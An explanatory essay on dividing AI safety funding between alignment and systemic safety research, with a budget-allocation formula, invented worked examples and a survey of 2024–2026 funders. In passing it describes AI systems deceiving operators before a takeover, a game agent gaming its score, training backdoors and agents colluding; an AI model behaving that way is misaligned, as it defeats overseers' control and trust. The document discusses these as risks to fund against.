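# How much AI safety funding systemic research should get: the disagreements that decide it

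## What systemic safety research is and how it differs from alignment research

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Nearly all of these systems are built with machine learning (ML), which means training a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Alignment research, the best-known part of the field, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Systemic safety research instead uses ML to reduce hazards in the setting where people use AI. It strengthens the defences of computer networks, helps institutions forecast events and make decisions, and improves cooperation between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision).

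A donor with a fixed sum for AI safety has to choose how much to give each kind of research. People who know the field well would divide the money very differently, and much of the difference probably comes from a few beliefs about risk, time and what research can achieve.

### A scheme with four parts

The division between systemic safety and alignment research comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote in 2021 and revised in 2022. The paper sorts open problems into four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

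Robustness research tries to build models that keep working when someone feeds them deliberately misleading inputs or when something very unusual happens. Monitoring research tries to detect problems early, for example by searching a model for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training to make the model misbehave on cue. Alignment research deals with hazards that come from the model itself because it pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program in a boat-racing game earned a high score without finishing the race by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

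Systemic safety covers what can go wrong even when the model itself is sound. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" compares this to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but misunderstanding and political turmoil still brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Earlier versions of the paper used other names for this area, including "External Safety", which older summaries still use. Those versions described only two branches, cybersecurity and decision-making, and mentioned cooperation as a possible future research area.

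*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the scheme with an influential 2016 list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which stayed closer to alignment and robustness. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the scheme was broad because he and his co-authors were writing for machine-learning researchers at large, and he wanted more than a third of them to work on safety. Because of this audience, they filled the systemic part with projects that a machine-learning researcher could start on, even though they considered laws and policy essential to safe deployment.

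In a follow-up post for readers who worry about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, Hendrycks uses a simple product to explain what some of this work does:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability to it. Systemic safety research works on background conditions that can raise or lower any of these three factors, rather than on a factor of its own. This is one reason its benefits are harder to estimate than those of a direct repair to a model.

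### The three branches

Cyberdefense research applies machine learning to the protection of computers. In a typical project, a model finds and patches flaws in software. It might read the code of a hospital's record system, mark a passage that would let an intruder in, write a corrected version and test that the program still works. Hendrycks supports this research because he thinks aligning a system achieves little if someone can hack it and use it for other ends. He wants the work to stay clearly defensive, so he accepts detectors but not automated penetration testers, which break into a system to expose its weaknesses. Finding and patching flaws comes close to that limit, since a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker.

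Forecasting and decision support aims to improve judgement in institutions, above all among political leaders. For example, a foreign ministry official might ask a model how likely it is that two neighbouring states will exchange fire before the end of the year. The model gathers news reports, past cases and statistics and returns a probability. Its builders can test it on history by giving it only the data from before a known event and asking for a prediction. They score it on accuracy and also on calibration, which means that about 70 per cent of the events to which it gave a 70 per cent probability should have happened. The branch also includes advisory tools that raise questions or options a minister has overlooked, without making predictions. Hendrycks has crises in mind, when leaders decide fast and on gut feeling, and he cites the Cuban Missile Crisis. The 2021 paper warns that officials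 may rely on such a tool too heavily, or take greater risks because they have it.

Cooperation research tries to make breakdowns in cooperation between agents rarer and less severe. For example, a project might train two agents that act for rival fishing companies to bargain over catch limits in a simulation, rewarding them for finding a limit that leaves both companies better off and then for keeping to it. The agents have to escape a poor equilibrium, a state in which everyone would gain if all changed course but nobody gains by changing alone. Hendrycks excludes ordinary communication between a robot and its user from this branch. He also warns that skill at cooperation can turn into skill at collusion, so he prefers to train general dispositions, such as a readiness to help strangers, over abilities that a closed group could use against everyone else.

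In the same post Hendrycks marked research areas from one to three for importance and for tractability, meaning how readily researchers can make progress. These are his marks for the alignment and systemic areas:

| Research area | Kind of research | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models from seeking power | Alignment | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | Alignment | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | Alignment | 3 | 2 |
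| Automated moral philosophy | Alignment | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefense | Systemic | 2 | 3 |
| Forecasting and decision support | Systemic | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperation | Systemic | 3 | 1 |

All seven areas got the top mark for neglectedness, meaning that few people worked on them. The marks are rough judgements from before the current generation of models, and some are surely out of date. Forecasting, for example, lost a point because the models of the time could not do it well. Still, a leading proponent of systemic safety rated none of its branches more important than alignment, and the one branch rated equally important got the lowest mark for tractability. On these marks alone, the case for systemic research would rest mainly on how easy it is to make progress in cyberdefense.

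### Where alignment research ends

Alignment research and systemic safety research differ in what a successful project changes. A successful alignment project changes the model itself, so that it pursues a better goal. Systemic research, such as work on cyberdefense or forecasting, can succeed without changing the model, by making the network it runs on harder to break into or by helping a government misjudge fewer crises.

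Alignment research and systemic safety research can each succeed while the other fails. A thief can steal an aligned model from an insecure server and retrain it. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is still dangerous on a secure server. Hendrycks adds that even if each very powerful system served one owner perfectly, the owners and their systems could still push one another into outcomes that none of them wanted.

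The test is harder to apply to cooperation research, which changes the dispositions of the agents themselves and so can look much like alignment research in the laboratory. It counts as systemic because the harm it addresses arises between agents, even when each agent does what its owner wants.

The scheme classes tools for looking inside a model, or for detecting behaviour that it hides, as monitoring. Many people would call this work alignment research, because a main reason for building the tools is to catch a misaligned model before it acts. A funder who counts it as alignment will see a larger and better-staffed alignment field than one who follows the scheme strictly.

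### Wider senses of "systemic" and "resilience"

The British government uses a similar term, "systemic AI safety", for something broader. Its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, at first concentrated on testing AI models. The institute extended that work with its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), arguing that risks depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate as well as on the models.

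The AI Security Institute defines systemic AI safety as a field that aims to understand and reduce the broader societal risks of deploying AI. The field covers what could go wrong when education, healthcare and finance adopt advanced AI, how AI agents might interact once they are widely used, and how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also covers changes in the labour market and misinformation; the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* mentions ideas for curbing the spread of fake images. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* traces the approach to safety engineering and to sociotechnical research, which studies the effects of AI on people and society, and distinguishes it from work on the models themselves. The institute created a separate fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project,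 according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

In the 2021 scheme, machine learning is the tool, whereas in the British programme AI is the source of the disturbance, and the remedy can be software, a guideline, an arrangement for sharing information or a new form of governance. Research that uses AI to defend critical infrastructure fits both. A study of how AI affects employment in banking could win a British grant, but it would not be systemic safety research as Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term.

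"Resilience" is a broader term still. The AI Security Institute uses it in *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced the institute's first 20 grants. The most prominent user is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company OpenAI. The foundation chose Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, to lead its work on AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares the task to building the fire departments, hydrants and codes that let cities live with fire. His programme begins with four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

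Only the cybersecurity area has much in common with systemic safety research, and the model safety area includes alignment research. Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of a larger task. This is an argument for funding more kinds of work, but it doesn't settle how much each should get. It also makes funding totals potentially misleading, because a total for "resilience" can include grants for pure alignment research.

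Some spending under these headings does not pay for research. The $1 billion commitment in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* covers subsidised access to the company's cyber models, plus training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This may well prevent attacks, but it expands access to existing tools, and a research funder would need to know what new tools the same money could have produced.

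From here on, "systemic safety research" means research that uses machine learning for cyberdefense, for forecasting and decision support, or for cooperation. Funding figures often use broader definitions, so a published total may overstate the funding for this narrower field.

### Failure paths and cruxes

Safety research is worth funding when it makes some bad outcome less likely. Three paths to such an outcome matter for the choice between alignment and systemic research.

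In an AI takeover, AI systems with misaligned goals seize control from people. They might deceive their operators about their plans until it is too late to stop them.

In a catastrophic attack, people use AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by designing a pathogen or disabling a whole country's power grids.

In a gradual or structural failure, people lose control or welfare step by step through competition, dependence or interaction between systems, rather than in a single seizure of power. Each step can look reasonable to whoever takes it, and people may never notice that something has gone wrong.

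As a first approximation, alignment research addresses takeover, cyberdefense addresses attacks, and cooperation research addresses gradual failure, but cyberdefense and cooperation research could also help prevent takeover. Hendrycks argues that cyberattacks would be one of the fastest ways for a superintelligent system to act on the world, so cyberdefense would partly protect against takeover. He also thinks that a group of cooperating AIs could hold back one that seeks power, if the group is stronger.

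People who disagree about how to split the funding may agree on most of this. Their disagreement comes from cruxes. A crux is a disputed belief that would change a person's decision if they changed their mind about it. Suppose a funder gives nearly all her money to alignment research because she expects advanced AI systems to have misaligned goals. If she would move half of it on learning that such goals are rare, their likelihood is a crux for her. She may also have firm views on whether a model can forecast better than a ministry's analysts, but that question is not a crux for her if her grants would stay the same either way. For another funder, the forecasting question may be a crux and the likelihood of misaligned goals may not.

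The disputed inputs to the decision are these:

- what each field already receives, and whether money is what holds it back;
- how likely AI systems are to have misaligned goals, and whether research can change that;
- how much of the risk is gradual or structural, and whether cooperation research lowers it;
- whether AI for cyberdefense prevents catastrophes or only everyday harm, such as fraud and extortion;
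- how soon transformative AI will arrive (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did), and whether results from research will be in use by then;
- whether institutions can adapt fast enough, and whether forecasting tools would help them;
- whether systemic research speeds up dangerous AI capabilities as a side effect;
- whether the two fields hire the same people, so that one grows at the other's expense.

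## A formula for dividing money between the two

Two people can agree about how likely misaligned goals are and still divide a budget differently, because one expects transformative AI in three years and the other in thirty. A funder can see how much this difference matters by using a short formula that turns probabilities, waiting times and amounts of money into a division of the budget, although the formula's simplifications fail in some realistic cases.

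Suppose a funder controls all spending on alignment research and systemic safety research, and wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe. She first gives each field a weight, a number for how much that chance falls when the field grows.

### The weight of a field

The funder estimates how likely each of the three failure paths is at today's level of spending. She then estimates what share of each risk a field would remove if its spending grew 2.72 times. For example, if a catastrophic attack has a 3 per cent chance of happening and the larger field would remove 5 per cent of that risk, the chance falls by 0.15 percentage points. She then adds up the reductions for all three paths.

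The figure 2.72 is the constant e, the base of natural logarithms, chosen only because it keeps the algebra short. Multiplying the share by 0.69 gives the share for each doubling, so research that removes 5 per cent of a risk for each 2.72-fold increase in spending removes about 3.5 per cent for each doubling.

Research may be too late to help if nobody has put it to use when transformative AI arrives. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does. Let T be the mean wait in years, and let L be the time to use, the number of years between funding research and its results being in use. The chance that transformative AI still has not arrived after L years is then exp(−L/T), which means e raised to the power −L/T. This chance is 61 per cent when L is half the mean wait and 37 per cent when L equals it.

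This calculation is crude. Few people's timelines follow an exponential distribution, and a better defence against hackers would be worth something even if it came late. The calculation also leaves out what other funders will do in later years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that accounting for this tends to favour early work and work on risks that might come early, because more people will probably work on the later risks in the future.

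With p for the probability of each path and r for the share of it that the field removes, the weight is:

k = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃) × exp(−L/T)

### From weights to a split

The next step needs an assumption about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Under logarithmic returns, each equal multiplication of spending brings the same further benefit, so going from 10 million to 20 million lowers the risk by as much as going from 20 million to 40 million. If A is spending on alignment research and S is spending on systemic research, the total risk removed is, up to a constant:

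k_A ln(A) + k_S ln(S)

The marginal value of alignment research, the risk removed by the next unit of money, is the slope of the first term, k_A/A. For systemic research it is k_S/S. Whenever one of these is higher than the other, the funder gains by moving a unit of money towards the higher one. As she does so its marginal value falls and the other rises, and she has nothing left to gain when they are equal:

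k_A / A = k_S / S

Rearranging this gives the systemic share, the part of the combined budget that should go to systemic research:

S / (A + S) = k_S / (k_A + k_S)

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, already uses the principle behind this step. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains that in its global health work, the foundation tries to fund its most cost-effective areas until the last dollar spent in each does the same amount of good.

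The split depends on which path someone worries about, how much each field can do about it, and how long the work takes to reach use. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a funder with twice the money should divide it in the same proportions. It doesn't depend on the overall level of risk either. If one person thinks every path is five times as likely as another person does, both weights grow fivefold and the split stays the same. Being more worried about AI in general is therefore no reason to favour either field.

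The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A funder who thinks a gradual failure would be half as bad as a takeover, perhaps because people could partly recover from it, can halve its probability before applying the formula.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are inventions. They show how the formula works and are not estimates of the real risks.

| Failure path | Probability | Share alignment removes | Share systemic removes | Alignment product | Systemic product |
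|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.0050 | 0.0010 |
| Catastrophic attack | 3% | 1% | 5% | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| Gradual or structural failure | 5% | 1% | 3% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Sum | 18% | | | 0.0058 | 0.0040 |

The mean wait for transformative AI in the example is 4 years. Alignment research takes 2 years to reach use, so it has a 60.7 per cent chance of being in time. Systemic research takes 4 years, because hospitals, ministries and power companies have to adopt its results, and its chance is 36.8 per cent. The weights are then:

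k_A = 0.0058 × 0.607 = 0.00352

k_S = 0.0040 × 0.368 = 0.00147

The best systemic share is 0.00147 / (0.00352 + 0.00147), or about 29.5 per cent.

A single cell of the table, takeover, accounts for 86 per cent of alignment's sum, so a funder who changes her estimate for takeover changes alignment's weight almost in proportion. The systemic sum is spread much more evenly over the three paths. The two extra years of waiting also lower systemic research's share considerably. Without any time factor, it would be 41 per cent.

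### What a small funder should do

Very few funders control a whole field. A small funder has to take everyone else's spending as given and ask where her next dollar would reduce risk the most. If returns are logarithmic, she compares k divided by current spending for each area.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two fields together spend 100, with 80 going to alignment research and 20 to systemic research. The next unit spent on alignment research removes 0.00352/80, or 0.000044, of risk. Spent on systemic research, it removes 0.00147/20, or about 0.000074, which is 1.67 times as much.

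A small funder with these beliefs should give all her money to systemic research, even though she thinks alignment deserves 70 per cent of the total. If systemic research already received 40 of the 100, she should give everything to alignment instead, with the same beliefs. So a funder's grants can be poor evidence of her beliefs about risk, and two funders who argue about their grants may disagree only about how much money each field already receives.

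Some donors fall between the small funder and the funder who controls everything. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* discusses one such donor, a very large foundation whose own spending drives down the value of its next grant. In the invented example, a donor should put about the first 13.5 units she adds into systemic research, which brings the systemic share up to 29.5 per cent, and split anything beyond that in the formula's proportions.

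### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the small-funder rule is a version of this framework. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines the three terms exactly, under slightly different names. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much people already spend on the problem. Multiplying the three terms gives the good done per extra dollar.

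In the formula, the path probabilities represent importance, the shares removed represent tractability, and dividing by present spending accounts for neglectedness. The chance of being in time is a separate factor, whereas the older framework would include it in tractability.

*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives a rough guide to the shares. Doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1 per cent where it is slow. The largest share in the invented example is 3.5 per cent per doubling, which is towards the slow end. 80,000 Hours scores a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain reduction of a tenth, so a share can also be an average for research that may either succeed completely or achieve nothing. However, Oehlsen reports that tractability is typically the hardest of the three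 factors to judge, and that many causes fall in a vague middle range where it barely separates them.

Hendrycks gave research areas marks under the same three headings, but the formula cannot use these marks directly. Three dots for importance do not mean three times as much risk as one dot. All the alignment and systemic areas also got the same mark for neglectedness, so the marks do not show the difference in neglectedness that decides a small funder's choice.

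How neglected a field looks depends on whose money a funder counts. Oehlsen counts "relevant" spending, meaning money aimed at the same problem through channels her foundation might also fund, and she usually leaves out private investment. 80,000 Hours likewise counts only direct effort, and then lowers its estimate of tractability if others are making progress for their own reasons. The choice matters a great deal for cyberdefense, where companies do similar work for profit. Suppose funders give 20 to systemic research on purpose while security companies spend 180 on much the same thing. A funder can count only the 20 and ask what another 34 would achieve in a field where companies have already taken many of the easy opportunities, or count all 200 and ask what another 344 would achieve. Dividing the effect of the 344 by the 20 would make systemic research look far better than it is.

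A difference in scope can mislead in the same way. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one. A funder who compares the best branch of systemic research with the average alignment project is therefore favoring systemic research from the start.

A more basic objection is that spending may be low because other funders who share her values have looked at the field and found little worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that the link between low spending and high marginal value weakens as more funders share one's values, and disappears in the extreme case. In the formula, if everyone else already divided their money by the right weights, the marginal values would be equal and the ratio would be 1 instead of 1.67. A funder who gets 1.67 should therefore ask what she knows that the others don't. She may have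 a good answer, for instance that other donors care mostly about takeover or that nobody has yet looked hard at the field. Without one, she should doubt her estimate of k_S.

### When the paths overlap

Adding up the three paths assumes that at most one could happen. But a world could suffer both an attack and a takeover, and preventing only one would not save it.

Overlap between the paths hardly matters with the invented probabilities. If the paths were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.1 per cent instead of 18, and the best systemic share would fall from 29.5 to 28.7 per cent. Overlap matters more to someone who puts the chance of takeover at 80 per cent and keeps the other inputs. The formula then gives a systemic share of 14 per cent, and correcting for overlap lowers it to about 11.5, because most of the attacks that systemic research prevented would be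 in worlds that a takeover ruined anyway.

The paths can also cause one another. Competition between companies might push them to release systems they have not tested properly, which would make takeover more likely. Research that eased the competition would then lower two risks, and the funder should count the second effect in the takeover row of the table, or she will give systemic research too little.

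### How fast returns diminish

The case for logarithmic returns comes mainly from a series of posts Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2014. He imagines a field as a collection of separate problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

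Suppose ten problems each take about 1 unit of effort to solve, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest need about 10 units for the first group, another 100 for the second and another 1,000 for the third. Each group brings roughly the same total benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so every tenfold increase in effort produces about the same amount of progress.

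Cotton-Barratt checked whether returns are still logarithmic when researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy. In one model, they know nothing about difficulty and work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have fallen by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice, because it arises as researchers run out of problems, and active fields usually find new ones.

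Some evidence from the history of science fits logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising spending, though this may have other causes.

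He claims the law holds only "over a reasonable range", and expects it to break down at the very start of a field and near its end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but square-root behaviour in young ones, where returns diminish more slowly. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. But both fields here are young, so his finding casts some doubt on the formula.

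*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a wider family of curves that includes both cases. In this family, the value of the next dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −η. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1, where doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar, and square-root returns are the case η = 0.5. Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries. With η = 0.375, doubling the spending reduces the value of the next dollar by only 23 per cent.

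The best split depends heavily on the choice of curve. The following figures use the same invented inputs and a starting split of 80 and 20, and assume the shares removed are right for spending near that level. The best systemic share is then 29.5 per cent with logarithmic returns, 41 per cent with square-root returns and about 50 per cent with η = 0.375. The next unit of money initially does 1.67 times as much good in systemic research as in alignment, and with a flatter curve more money has to move before the two marginal values are equal. At a starting split of 60 and 40, alignment has the higher marginal value, so the systemic share falls, to 21 per cent with square-root returns. If systemic research, as the younger field, had square-root returns while alignment had logarithmic ones, the best systemic share from 80 and 20 would be about 36 per cent.

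Which curve fits safety research is an open question. In a comment on the post about Pareto distributions, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his own model for the difficulty of finding breakthroughs. But he said a Pareto distribution, which has many opportunities that are only slightly effective, might suit research funding better, because there is plenty of mediocre research to fund. This uncertainty matters less for the small-funder rule than for the formula for the whole budget. If the estimates of k are right for spending near today's level, the rule leads to the same choice of field whatever the curve's shape at higher spending.

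Because the logarithm's slope is infinite at zero, the formula assigns some money to any field with a positive weight, however small that weight is. A funder who thinks the first few grants to a field would achieve nothing has to adjust for that separately.

### Research that is worth nothing until it is finished

Some research may bring no benefit until it reaches a certain size. A tool that patches half the flaws in a power grid's software may not stop an attacker who needs only one. *Against neglectedness* argues that the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework fails in such cases, where progress does little good until someone combines the pieces at the end.

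A threshold is less of a problem for the formula if nobody knows where it is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models a problem where spending brings no benefit until it reaches a total of D, which solves the problem completely. If D is as likely to lie between 1 million and 10 million as between 10 million and 100 million, each tenfold increase in spending has the same chance of reaching it. The expected benefit then grows with the logarithm of spending, even though the actual benefit comes all at once.

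A known threshold is different because it can turn the split into an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose, in the invented example, that systemic research achieves nothing below 40 units out of 100 and reaches its full benefit at 40. Spending 29.5 would be wasted, so the funder should spend either 40 or nothing. Spending 40 leaves alignment with 60 instead of 100, which, at alignment's weight, adds 0.18 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. She should spend the 40 only if systemic research would reduce that chance by more than 0.18 points, after allowing for the possibility that it comes too late.

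A funder will rarely learn quickly which situation she is in. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. When an approach fails, the idea may have been bad or the problem may be hard. A few disappointing grants in forecasting research, for example, would not show that the threshold is out of reach.

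### When one field changes the value of the other

The formula adds the benefits of the two fields, as if neither affected what the other can achieve, but defences often come in layers. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes 2021) describes a model in which the chance that a disaster causes extinction is the chance that it starts, times the chance that it then grows, and so on. If alignment research halved the chance that an AI system attempts a takeover and cyberdefense halved the chance that an attempt succeeds, together they would remove three quarters of the risk, whereas adding their benefits would give all of it. Each field would be worth less because of the other's success. The overlap is trivial at the small shares in the invented example, where removing 5 per cent of the risk and then 1 per cent of what is left removes 5.95 per cent in total instead of 6.

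Two fields can also depend on each other, as alignment and security do if thieves can retrain a stolen model. In the extreme case, the chance of avoiding takeover is the chance that alignment research succeeds multiplied by the chance that security research does. If both chances rise with the logarithm of spending from the same starting level, the best split is half and half, even when the same increase in spending raises one field's chance far more than the other's. A funder who took this view of takeover would have to give systemic research much more than 29.5 per cent, and she wouldn't need to know which field makes faster progress.

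## What each field is paid now and whether money is the scarce input

A donor using the small-funder rule has to know how much funding alignment research and systemic research already receive. Funders published many figures in 2025 and 2026, but most are totals for broad programmes that mix both kinds of research with other work.

### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations).

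Alignment research in the narrow sense may have been a small part of the 2024 total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts funding for technical alignment and oversight that year at about $12 million. That is 7 per cent of the $168 million total, although the two counts may not cover the same grants. The foundation has since approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. The grant is the foundation's largest ever for AI safety and about 13 times Transformer's figure for 2024.

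Some of its other large grants are hard to class as either kind of research. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. It is known for work on AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing damage even if its goals are misaligned. Much of that work would probably count as monitoring under the 2021 scheme. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years. It measures progress in AI, which is neither alignment nor systemic research.

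The OpenAI Foundation is new to giving at this scale. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but it now owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026. A few months later Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he didn't say how much would go to each of the four areas. Cybersecurity may be a late addition, since Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* had named only young people, biosecurity and model safety as the first areas for resilience funding.

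The British figures are easier to compare because the same institute ran a fund for each field. The UK AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications for its systemic grants and gave each up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million for over 60 projects, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. Alignment therefore got about seven times as much, and the average alignment grant was more than twice the largest systemic one.

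The gap is much wider under the narrower definition of systemic research. Judging by their titles, only three of the 20 systemic projects clearly fit it, all on cooperation or competition between AI agents. Together they received at most £600,000. Most of the others study how AI affects settings such as hospitals, courts and workplaces. One, on how AI systems should make hard choices, looks more like alignment research. The Alignment Project also covers more than alignment. The first of the two goals in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is control research.

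Neither British fund is a steady source of income. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second alignment round for that summer, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Companies and charities also supplied part of the money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is probably the most important private funder of cooperation research. It plans to give about $100 million in 2026, but that total also has to cover work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and causes outside AI.

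### A rough sorting

| Programme | Amount | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, whole AI safety portfolio | over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mixed |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | $160 million | Alignment |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | over $130 million | Mixed; cybersecurity is one of four areas |
| UK Alignment Project | over £27 million | Alignment and control |
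| UK systemic grants | up to £4 million | Three of 20 projects fit the narrow definition |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $100 million planned for 2026 | Mixed; includes cooperation |

Adding up announcements would count some of this money twice. The research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), and Coefficient Giving, one of its main supporters, presumably includes its share of that in its own total.

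A small funder doesn't need an exact split. With the invented weights of the running example, she should give to systemic research as long as it receives less than 29.5 per cent of the combined spending. The Resolution grant and the Alignment Project together come to about $194 million at the exchange rate in BusinessToday, so systemic research would need about $81 million to reach that share. The three British cooperation projects provide less than $1 million. To supply the rest alone, the OpenAI Foundation would have to spend more than 60 per cent of its announced resilience grants on cyberdefence research, which is unlikely because cybersecurity is only one of four areas.

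Systemic research is probably below the threshold if only philanthropic and public AI safety money counts. The estimate is fragile, because about $840 million of Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is still unsorted, and the "security" part of it could include a lot of cyberdefence. The estimate also excludes government cyber programmes. For instance, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and patch software flaws, which is systemic safety research even though it isn't labelled that way.

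### What companies already pay for

Companies spend money on both fields for their own reasons, and counting this spending could reverse which field appears better funded. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest substantially in model safety and that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, but he gives no figures for either. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment is more than seven times the foundation's first round of resilience grants, although subsidised access to its own products may cost the company less than the stated amount.

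How much company spending makes a field less neglected depends on who benefits from the spending. A bank that buys better defences mostly protects itself. Zaremba therefore intends to focus on important organisations that have less money and will be slow to set up AI-based defences. A grant for tools that a small water company can run may still be worth a lot after banks have spent billions, but one for a tool that banks would have bought anyway is worth very little.

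AI companies have a similar incentive to work on alignment, since customers want models that do what they are told. OpenAI still funded the Alignment Project, saying that outside teams can try ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It also wants some research to remain useful if today's dominant methods don't scale. A funder who accepts this reasoning should not count all company spending as a substitute for alignment grants. Cooperation research probably has the weakest commercial backing, because a company gains little from preventing a breakdown in cooperation between other companies' agents.

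Zaremba goes beyond alignment because AI is spreading through many sectors and countries at once. He argues that society will need independent research, public infrastructure, industry-wide coordination and new kinds of expertise, none of which comes from improving a model. For the first grants, he and his colleagues looked for large, near-term risks where money could have an immediate effect.

This differs from the formula's aim of lowering the chance of catastrophe. Research on how chatbots affect children could easily meet Zaremba's test while doing almost nothing to prevent a takeover or a catastrophic attack. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* justified its 2025 funding by the harm that misaligned AI systems could do. The OpenAI Foundation didn't choose the areas in its broader programme by how many catastrophes they would prevent per dollar, so the programme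 isn't evidence that systemic research prevents more.

### Do the two fields compete for money?

Funding systemic research does not always reduce funding for alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, might fund a project to protect hospitals from hackers but have no plan to spend that money on alignment if the project falls through. The two fields compete more directly at Coefficient Giving, where one portfolio covers both technical safety and security. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that his foundation and OpenAI's overlap in several areas, including AI resilience. If one of them pays for a cyberdefence project, the other can spend its money elsewhere.

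Even within one portfolio, staff time may limit grants more than money does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing keeping it from achieving more. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do the main work of investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If those people direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million a year on average.

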